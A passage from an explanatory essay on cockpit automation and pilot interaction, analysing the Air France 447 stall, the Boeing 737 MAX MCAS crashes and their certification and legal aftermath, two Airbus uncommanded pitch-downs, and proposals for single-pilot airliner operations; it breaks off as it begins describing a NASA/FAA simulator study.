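In the last second the nose was still pointing 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, about as fast as it was moving forward.

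The original fault was brief, with the left speed display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for 61 seconds at most. Investigators simulated the first minute without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. A pilot had to keep the wings level, but it was best to make almost no pitch inputs.

### What the aircraft no longer prevented

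A control law is the set of rules by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In the A330's normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight. With the stick centred, the computers hold the flight path roughly steady and adjust the trim automatically. They also block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Flight 447's computers switched to alternate 2B, a control law used when they have rejected all three sources of air data.

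| | Normal law | Alternate 2B law |
|---|---|---|
| Stick forward or back | Requests a load factor | Requests a load factor |
| Stick sideways | Requests a rate of roll | Moves the roll surfaces directly |
| Load factor limit | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch and bank limits | Yes | No |
| High-speed protection | Yes | No |
| Stall protection | Holds the angle of attack below the stall, even with the stick fully back | None, only a warning |

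A third law, direct law, removes all the protections and connects the stick's position to the surfaces in every direction.

The change to alternate law was hard to feel as the aircraft approached a stall. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up as the speed falls, so he can feel that he is slowing down. In alternate law, the A330 could slow into a stall without any input on the stick. During the stall warning, its horizontal stabilizer moved automatically from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The BEA thought the missing feedback could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognize the approaching stall. The left copilot read out "alternate law protections", but the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant. He may still have held the common belief that an Airbus cannot stall, which is true in normal law.

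Airbus's limits in normal law are hard, so no amount of force on the stick will take the aircraft past them. The Boeing 777's limits are softer. Its control column becomes heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, and its wheel resists banking beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot can override both by applying more force.

Hard limits let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wings can give, without having to judge where the stall begins. Soft limits let pilots exceed them in emergencies that nobody foresaw. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific by pulling about 5 g, twice the load an Airbus would allow, and landed with a damaged tail, although a protected aircraft might never have entered that dive. Soft limits also let pilots feel when they are reaching the limit and push through it if the computer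 is acting on false sensor data, a danger that later became notorious on the Boeing 737 MAX, in another kind of system.

Flight 447 doesn't settle the argument over hard limits. Airbus's designers had good reason to make the software withdraw the limits when air data became unreliable, and the 777 also loses its protections when it falls back to a simpler mode. The weakness of hard limits is that pilots get used to them and then lose them in the middle of an emergency. The software had given the crew of Flight 447 nearly complete authority over the aircraft, and the control surfaces followed their inputs throughout, but the crew did not know what to do with that authority.

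### Two sticks that move separately

Each Airbus pilot flies with a small sidestick by the outer hand. The two sticks are not linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other's stick stays still. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs, unless one pilot presses a button to take priority.

The left copilot could therefore infer what the pilot flying was doing only from the instruments. He noticed the climb, told the pilot flying several times to descend, and saw the nose come down. He then went back to diagnosing the fault, probably thinking the problem was under control, but the aircraft was still climbing. At 2:11:37 he said "controls to the left" and took priority, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. Late in the descent, both pilots moved their sticks at the same time.

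The BEA says that one pilot cannot easily see the other's inputs, and that darkness and cloud also made the aircraft's attitude harder to monitor. It does not list the separate sticks among the causes or recommend linking them, which seems inadequate. A linked stick or a conventional column held far back would at least have shown the returning captain, standing behind both pilots, what the pilot flying was doing. But seeing it would have helped only someone who already suspected a stall, and at San Francisco three pilots overlooked thrust levers that were plainly at idle. Some newer aircraft, such as Gulfstream's G500 business jet, have sidesticks that electronically copy each other's movements.

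### A warning that returned when the nose came down

The stall warning is a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", followed by a chirping noise. It depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which are small vanes that need enough airflow to point the right way. When the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, the computers treat the vanes' readings as invalid, which prevents false alarms but also silences the warning.

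In the stall, the air met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which made the angle-of-attack readings invalid. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, when the angle of attack was more than 40 degrees and the aircraft was in more danger than before. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have inferred that lowering the nose caused the stall and raising it ended it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling back, and it stopped.

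The intermittent stall warning probably did not decide the outcome. The warning had first sounded correctly and continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain arrived just as it began to come and go. The BEA concluded that this intermittency may have made the situation considerably harder for him to understand, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

An earlier, less famous interruption of the stall warning may have done more harm. The pilot's first pull on the sidestick set off the warning within seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, and it should have continued for several more seconds. But the angle of attack that triggers it depends on speed, and with all three probes iced over, the computers used the higher threshold for slow flight, about 10 degrees, so the warning stopped. The left copilot asked, "What is that?" The crew had just lost their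 speed readings, and two brief bursts of an alarm would have seemed like another false indication.

### The green bars

On the A330, a pilot can fly the pitch that the autopilot's computers recommend by keeping the aircraft symbol on the flight director's horizontal guidance bar. The guidance bars disappear when those computers lose two of their three air data sources, and reappear automatically when the readings agree again. But the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot switches them back on.

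The flight director bars vanished and returned several times. Before the autopilot disconnected, they had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they were in a vertical speed mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute. They appeared again four seconds before the continuous stall warning, with a target of 1,400 feet per minute, and stayed for almost a minute. Only the small mode display, the same kind of strip the Asiana pilots missed, showed the change of mode.

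When the bars returned, a reasonable pilot could have assumed that their data was good again and read them as an instruction to raise the nose. The BEA considered it likely that they influenced the pilot flying, though it could not be sure that he followed them. During the stall warning he kept the aircraft symbol close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The bars may also have led him to hold about 12.5 degrees of pitch, the figure in the stall warning drill for takeoff, where full thrust and a raised nose can work. Of the cockpit features, this one is the most likely to have affected the outcome, because it was active while the crew could still have recovered. It cannot explain the first pull, which came before the bars had shown any climb.

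### Why nobody lowered the nose

One explanation is that the pilots lost situation awareness. In Endsley's terms, they reached the first level, perception, since they announced the loss of speed readings within about eleven seconds, but they never reached the second, comprehension. This describes their state of mind accurately but doesn't explain how they got there. The pilot's actions are easier to understand if he believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

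Several things could have suggested this to him:

- A message on the central warning screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum.
- As the probes cleared, the displayed speed jumped upwards, so an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead pointed to acceleration.
- The stalling wings shook the aircraft. Pilots learned to associate such buffeting with both high and low speed, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

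The pilot raised the nose, which is a sensible way to slow down, but he also applied full thrust, a standard response to a stall. He may have believed at different moments that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was stalling.

The BEA put more weight on startle, the involuntary reaction to a sudden event, and on the crew's lack of practice. Cruise had been quiet, and the autopilot disconnected just as the pilot flying was worrying about the storms ahead. Neither copilot had trained in hand flying at high altitude, where the margin between the normal angle of attack and the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees. They had practised approaching a stall in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. This differs from Bainbridge's worry that operators would lose their manual skills by watching automation, because these pilots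 had never had the chance to learn to hand fly at high altitude.

Startle explains the first abrupt pull better than it explains the minutes that followed, and the BEA admits that the continued nose-up input is harder to understand. In experiments with cars, people also respond poorly in the first seconds after control returns to them, but most then improve. This crew got worse because their growing confusion and the unstable flight path made each other worse. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then identify the problem, but this crew had done neither.

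In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton object to explaining the crash by the pilots' thinking. They treat situation awareness as spread across the crew, the instruments and the computers, which must pass it between them in what they call transactions. They argue that the whole system lost awareness because some transactions never took place and others were incomplete or misunderstood.

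The investigation found that the computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the central warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. No message identified the cause, so none directed the crew to the right procedure. The computers also used the angle of attack, the only value that would have shown the stall directly, but the cockpit did not display it. The pilot flying never told his colleague what he was trying to do.

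The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. None of the crews appeared to have carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Reports from a wider group show that many pilots thought the warning made no sense. The Flight 447 crew's confusion was therefore ordinary, which supports Salmon, Walker and Stanton. But the other aircraft generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents. Their pilots had much the same displays and changed the pitch little. The displays can explain why the Flight 447 crew did not diagnose the problem, but they cannot by themselves explain a climb of 3,000 feet. Startle followed by a mistaken fear of flying too fast better explains the climb, though the recorders cannot confirm what the pilot believed.

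### New probes and new training

Air France had known about the icing and had started to replace its probes in April 2009. The first aircraft received the new model on May 30, two days before the crash, and the airline finished the rest by June 11. The European regulator, EASA, had earlier decided not to require airlines to change the probes. After the crash, it banned the old model from the A330 and A340 and allowed the newer one from the same maker in only one of the three positions. It also proposed certification standards that cover ice crystals.

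That summer Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session, which covered unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flight in alternate law and approaches to a stall. The BEA asked EASA to require regular practice in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and to include surprises in training. Regulators largely adopted these recommendations. US airlines have had to train their pilots in full stalls since 2019, and Europe introduced compulsory courses in recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of attitudes or speeds. However, pilots who are surprised repeatedly in a simulator come to expect it.

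For the cockpit, the BEA recommended that EASA review the automatic return of the flight-director bars and make them either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. It also asked EASA to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and to consider adding a visual stall warning, a dedicated message for problems like the blocked probes, and a display of the angle of attack. These were requests to review designs, so they did not oblige Airbus to change anything. EASA's test pilots repeated the blocked-probe failure in a simulator and kept the failure's severity rating at "major", although the investigators had found that the crew's behaviour did not support the assumptions behind that rating.

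### The manslaughter case

The criminal case took much longer than the investigation. Investigating magistrates dismissed it in 2019, but an appeal court sent Airbus and Air France to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed.

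On May 21, 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the judges called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks such as probe icing and inadequate training.

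The Cour d'appel de Paris found that the evidence did not support the defence's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and so broke the chain of causation. It treated Air France's missing and unsuitable training on iced probes as negligence that had contributed indirectly, but certainly, to the deaths. Both courts found fault with the companies but disagreed over whether that fault had caused the crash. The 13 earlier incidents can support either side's argument. The other crews had kept control, which suggests that better training was not indispensable. But they had also failed to use the procedure, so the companies had reason to doubt that pilots would respond as assumed in the safety case.

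The word "solely" seems to conflict with the investigators' list of causes, which includes the pilot's inputs. But the two bodies were answering different questions, since the BEA does not assign blame and the pilots were not on trial. The judgment resembles what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because it places responsibility beyond the cockpit, with organizations that knew about the danger and could have prepared the crew for it.

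In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions. Air France said it would appeal, noting that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced its own appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews how judges applied the law and does not retry the facts.

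## Boeing 737 MAX: software authority that pilots did not know about

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had authority over the tail that the pilots' manuals did not mention. Twice in five months, it pushed an aircraft's nose down soon after takeoff because one sensor was sending false readings. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the model, in the United States for 20 months and elsewhere for longer.

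### A fix for the feel of the controls

A 737 pilot controls pitch in two ways. Pulling or pushing the column moves the elevators. A thumb switch on the control wheel moves the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that carries the elevators. Pilots trim with this switch until the aircraft holds its path with no force on the column. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, with zero at the full nose-down position.

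The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings that tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. That would have made the column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules forbid. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, says Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch. MCAS met both aims by trimming the nose down at high angles of attack, so that the pilot had to pull harder.

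MCAS acted only with the autopilot off, the flaps up and the measured angle of attack above a threshold that varied with speed. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. That computer read only the sensor on its own side.

In Boeing's first design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled poorly near the stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speed, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from its neutral position, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its nose-down limit.

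JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the international review of the certification, reports that MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, while the pilot's switch moved it at 0.2 with the flaps up. A full activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds, and a pilot needed more than twelve to undo it. Pressing the switch stopped MCAS at once but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again from the stabilizer's current position. A pilot who trimmed for only four seconds after a full activation recovered 0.8 degrees, and the next activation added to the remaining 1.7.

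Boeing also disabled a safeguard from earlier 737s, on which pulling the column back interrupts any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so the MAX switched the safeguard off whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, a pilot's natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

Also in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, arguing that it worked in the background and crews were not expected to encounter it. The FAA agreed. According to JATR, the FAA's board for pilot training did not fully understand MCAS and so could not judge what pilots needed to learn.

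### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The new one read 21 degrees too high. The installation test should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the results.

As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for most of the flight. Messages also warned that the speed and altitude readings on the captain's and first officer's sides differed. The pilots never saw the message that would have pointed to the cause, a warning that the readings from the angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing had intended that message for every MAX, but the delivered software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20 percent of airlines had done. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged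 that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds and the stabilizer went from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back and asked for the flaps again. With the flaps out, MCAS could not act, so the crew had found a cure without knowing it. About two minutes later the flaps came up again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of them. A selection of the cycles that followed, from the flight recorder, shows how control was lost:

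| Time (UTC) | MCAS trims nose-down | Pilot trims nose-up | Stabilizer (units) | Pull on column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:27 | 2 s | Captain, 6 s | 6.2 | |
| 23:26:00 | 7 s | Captain, 6 s | 5.6 | |
| 23:28:01 | 7 s | Captain, 7 s | 5.3 | |
| 23:29:53 | 6 s | Captain, 3 s | 4.5 | |
| 23:30:18 | 6 s | Captain, 9 s | 5.5 | |
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | First officer, 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | First officer, 1 s and 4 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
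| 23:31:27 | 8 s | First officer, 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | First officer, 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ends | | | |

The captain countered 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes, then asked the first officer to take over without mentioning that he had been trimming constantly. In the next 50 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for 10. The first officer pulled back with up to 103 pounds of force. Certification rules allow a design to require no more than 75 pounds, for a short time and with both hands. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

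The first officer spent most of the flight on the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which could not have stopped the trim. The captain first asked for it at 23:21:37, and the first officer, who at first could not find it, began reading it at 23:25:17. The runaway-stabilizer checklist could have stopped the trim, because it ends with two cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. But pilots knew a runaway as a continuous movement, and this movement stopped whenever they trimmed and did not resume for five seconds afterwards. KNKT also thought the noise of the stick shaker could have masked the sound of the trim wheels turning beside the pilots' knees.

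The captain had the means to stop MCAS but did not know enough to choose them. Effective control also requires that a pilot's inputs override the software, and the captain could override MCAS with his thumb switch but not by pulling on the column.

### Ethiopian 302 and the wheel that would not turn

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to describe in the flight manual what a false angle-of-attack reading could do. The agency told pilots to respond with the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information that the Lion Air crew had lacked.

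Shortly after liftoff, their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations based on preliminary data, describes what followed. MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds once the flaps were up, and the captain only partly reversed it. MCAS then activated again, and he reversed the second movement but not the rest of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which stopped MCAS but also froze the stabilizer in a nose-down position.

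On the previous generation of the 737, one switch cut off the autopilot's trim and the other cut off the pilots' electric trim. On the MAX, either switch cut off both. The crew therefore could not use the switches to stop MCAS without also losing their electric trim, which left them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The first officer tried this and said it was not working.

The wheel turns a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. The stabilizer was set nose-down, so the pilots were pulling back to hold the nose up, and the air loads on the raised elevators pressed the stabilizer harder against the screw. JATR notes that the force needed on the wheel grows with speed and with the distance from the trimmed position. Air loads rise roughly with the square of speed, so going from 250 to 340 knots increases them by about 85 percent. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft had exceeded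 its 340-knot limit. Manuals for early 737s described a technique in which pilots briefly relaxed the pull, let the nose drop, turned the wheel while the load was off, and repeated. This technique needs height, but the aircraft was close to the ground.

The recorder shows two electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so someone had evidently switched the trim motor back on. The inputs were too short to help. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft dived.

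### The case that better pilots would have coped

The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor from Denpasar to Jakarta. They set the switches to cutout, trimmed by hand and landed safely. The captain of the flight that crashed also showed that steady trimming could hold the aircraft. According to training records, his first officer had trouble with manual flying and with finding the right checklist. In comments on Ethiopia's final report of December 2022, the NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Reducing thrust and trimming fully before using the cutout switches would probably have saved the Ethiopian flight. Boeing's bulletin to pilots mentioned trimming first, but only in a note at the end.

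The crew who succeeded are weaker evidence than they seem. They had an additional pilot in the cockpit and knew about the earlier faults before departure, yet they still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution. Their captain did not understand what had happened, and his report to the engineers left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, so the next crew began without that information.

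Better training could well have changed the outcome of either flight, but that would not make the design acceptable. US rules require that pilots can counter a control failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". Boeing had to show that average crews could do this, and only one of the three crews who faced the failure in airline service countered it. The NTSB also wrote in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. Boeing had taken the function out of the manual, so it cannot appeal to pilots' training on it.

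### Four seconds and a hazard class

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Certification uses a functional hazard assessment, which classifies each failure by its effects. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight "major", meaning it could increase the crew's workload or reduce control but would not cause a disaster. The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million.

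The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognize the stabilizer movement, counter it with the column, immediately trim away the force and, if the movement continued, carry out the runaway procedure from memory. FAA guidance supported this assumption. The FAA advised test pilots to allow about one second to recognize a failure and three more before reacting, and manufacturers used the four-second total to predict how quickly airline pilots would react. MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle.

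JATR found no studies to support those times. The three-second figure went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance was meant for test pilots, who, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight, know which failure is coming and what to do about it. JATR cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

Flight recorder data show that the Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, faster than Boeing had assumed. But he did not trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight. Pilots reacted to the force on the column but, contrary to Boeing's assumption, did not consistently follow with enough trim. Assuming a reaction time longer than four seconds would have corrected only part of the mistake, because the first officer's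 trim inputs came soon enough but were too short.

To simulate the failure, Boeing's engineers moved the simulator's stabilizer directly, so the test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude warnings. NTSB staff concluded that neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment had examined how those alerts would affect a crew's choice of procedure. Boeing's engineers and pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, reasoning that the pilot would retrim each time. The simulator's trim wheel also lacked realistic resistance, so the tests could not have revealed the difficulty the Ethiopian crew had turning it by hand.

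KNKT's report is inconsistent on whether pilots ever tried the full 2.5 degrees. In one place KNKT describes a low-speed simulator test to the maximum, with a rating of "minor", but in another it writes that no test went beyond 0.6 degrees. Boeing did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment after raising the limit, and the FAA's specialists may not have known of the change.

A "major" rating exempted Boeing from tracing how a single broken part could lead to the failure, and it allowed the use of one sensor. KNKT estimates that the sensor fails once in a million hours, too often for a "hazardous" failure, but bases this on a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's data are more informative, with 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack data, in 240 million flight hours over 17 years. That is about one in 10 million hours, right at the limit for "hazardous".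 A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single sensor, however reliable, because FAA guidance did not accept a design in which one failure could destroy the aircraft.

### Three rules about what a crew can manage

US and European standards for large aircraft share most of their numbering, and three of the rules deal with whether a crew can manage a system.

| Rule | What the design must achieve | Evidence from the manufacturer |
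|---|---|---|
| 25.1302, design for crew use | Trained crews can safely do all their tasks with the equipment, alone and in combination. Its behaviour is predictable, they can intervene, and they can manage their own errors. | Design descriptions and comparisons with proven equipment, and for new or complex functions, trials with pilots in mock-ups, simulators or flight |
| 25.1309, failure analysis | The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. The crew learn of unsafe conditions in time to correct them. | Hazard classes, studies of how failures arise and combine, calculated probabilities, and tests of the crew actions that the analysis relies on |
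| 25.1322, alerting | Crews can identify the problem and the right action, even when several alerts come together. | A ranking of alerts by urgency, and demonstrations that pilots notice and understand them in foreseeable conditions |

The first rule was the best suited to MCAS, since it covers predictability and the pilot's ability to intervene. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing assessment under 25.1302, and nobody assessed it under that rule. The rule covers equipment "intended for flightcrew members' use", and MCAS had no switch or display of its own. A narrow reading would therefore exclude software like MCAS, which pilots are least likely to know about.

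The MAX also met only parts of 25.1322. Regulators may certify a new version of an old aircraft mainly on what has changed, and much of the 737's cockpit dated back to its original approval in 1967. Boeing argued that new alerts would confuse pilots who moved between the MAX and the older model. JATR points out that some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and that the first officer of Ethiopian 302 had gone straight to it as a new pilot. JATR's list of the paragraphs of 25.1322 that the MAX met does not include the one requiring a way to silence false alerts that interfere with flying, such as the stick shaker on Lion Air 610.

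### Redesigning MCAS, and the rules

The FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues in its review of the MAX, followed by its repeated commands. Boeing changed both. MCAS now acts only if the two sensors agree, acts once for each high reading, and can never move the stabilizer further than the pilot can counter by pulling on the column. This last limit gives the pilot precedence over the software again, which protects a crew even if they never work out what is happening. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots, which Boeing had set out to avoid.

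In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations about the certification process because the FAA was still using it for other aircraft. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider every assessment that assumes pilots will respond promptly and correctly, this time accounting for all the accompanying alerts, and to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions. It also asked for systems that show pilots the most urgent action when many alerts arrive at once. The NTSB compared the two accidents with Air France 447, where the messages had also failed to lead the crew to the right procedure. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, "The crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed," according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

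The joint review, by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, focused more on who had checked the aircraft. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing, and an FAA office of 45 people oversaw that unit. Documents described MCAS in fragments, so few FAA specialists could have seen the whole system. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They also wanted manufacturers to remove hazards by design before relying on pilots to handle them.

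Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. If a system can change the flight path without a command from the crew, manufacturers must now disclose to the FAA how it works and how it can fail. The act gave the FAA a say in choosing the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and it prohibited managers from interfering with them. It also ordered research on human factors in certification.

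In August 2024 the FAA revised 25.1309 and related rules, adopting work that an industry committee had finished in 2001. JATR had criticized the delay. The text of the rule now forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and it tightens the limits on hidden faults that leave an aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. This would not necessarily have caught MCAS, because Boeing trusted the pilots to respond and so had not classed the failure as catastrophic. The human-factors part of the accompanying guidance addresses that assumption more directly. Under it, a manufacturer that counts on crew action should verify that pilots will recognize the indication and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should consult human-factors specialists where appropriate. The guidance sets no standard test for this, so much still depends on how demanding the regulator is.

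### Alerting on the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The 2020 act also required any airliner certified after December 27, 2022 to have an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The 737 has no such system. Its two newest versions, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10, were going to miss the deadline, and Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from the rest of the family would create new risks. Relatives of the victims opposed an exemption. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the act.

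In exchange, the law requires every MAX to have a third, calculated source of angle of attack to compare with the two sensors, and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both from one year after the MAX 10 is certified, and existing aircraft from three years after. At the start of 2026, neither the MAX 7 nor the MAX 10 had been certified, and Boeing expected approval of both that year. The additions would have helped the Lion Air crew, but they address only one kind of false data. A pilot facing some other fault with many symptoms will still have to work out from separate lights and messages which checklist to follow first.

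### Two Airbus dives

Adding sensors alone does not prevent this kind of failure. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with three angle-of-attack sources, was cruising off Western Australia when it pitched down twice without a command from the pilots. Australian investigators found that one of the three air data units had been sending bursts of false values. The flight-control computers were programmed to ignore a sudden spike and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present just as that time ran out, the computers accepted it. They then responded as if the aircraft were near a stall and lowered the nose, using the envelope protection that Flight 447 had lost.

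The captain pulled his sidestick back at once, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive and 400 in the second. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and many were thrown against the ceiling. The crew recovered and landed because the command was brief and they had plenty of height. Nothing in their training could have prevented the injuries, which came within seconds, and Airbus changed the algorithm afterwards.

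On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down briefly with the autopilot on. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data when it ran a recent version of the software. On November 28, Airbus and the European regulator told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before their next normal flights. Most needed only a return to the previous software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By December 1, airlines had fixed all but about 100. After the Lion Air 610 crash, by contrast, regulators left MCAS unchanged and relied on a new page in the manual until the second crash.

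## One pilot in the cockpit, and software that can land without one

Every airliner in the accidents above carried at least two pilots. Manufacturers would like approval for airliners to fly with one pilot for part or all of a flight. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way.

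European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, points out that US rules also require two pilots on large aircraft and more on long-haul flights.

### Who wants fewer pilots

Airlines carry the extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can rest in turns. With eMCO, two pilots could take turns resting without the extra crew. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues expect smaller crews to cut operating costs without reducing safety, if airlines introduce them properly (*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*). Harris reports in *Single-pilot airline operations* (2023) that most major manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft.

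The industry has removed a crew member before. In the late 1960s, Boeing simplified the 737's systems so that it needed no flight engineer. Boyd (2012) recalls in *The FAA Transport Airplane Directorate perspective on single pilot transports* that Boeing made its case by showing that the pilots had less work in a two-person 737 than in a three-person 727. But this is only a partial precedent for single-pilot flight, because the two remaining pilots could still check each other, and either could land if the other collapsed.

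Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The European Cockpit Association argues that eMCO is meant to extend the legal limits on flying time and that single-pilot flight is the intended next step. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* accuses supporters of risking safety to save money. The unions have jobs to protect, but they have a point about flying time. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit on the assumption that the limits would stay as they are, so the business case seems to depend on extending them.

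### One pilot against two in a 737 simulator

NASA and the FAA tried to measure what the second pilot contributes. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes the experiment. Thirty-six airline pilots, paired into 18 crews, flew a 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. Some flew as a normal pair. In other crews the captain rested in his seat, cut off from sight and sound, until he returned to help. The rest flew alone. The researchers then introduced six kinds of failure.

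One was a broken drive shaft on the left generator. The remaining generator could not power everything, so the aircraft switched off equipment in an order that the pilots could not predict. Several warning lights came on, each with its own checklist, but only one checklist disconnected the broken drive and so prevented further damage. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, compared six flights in each arrangement:

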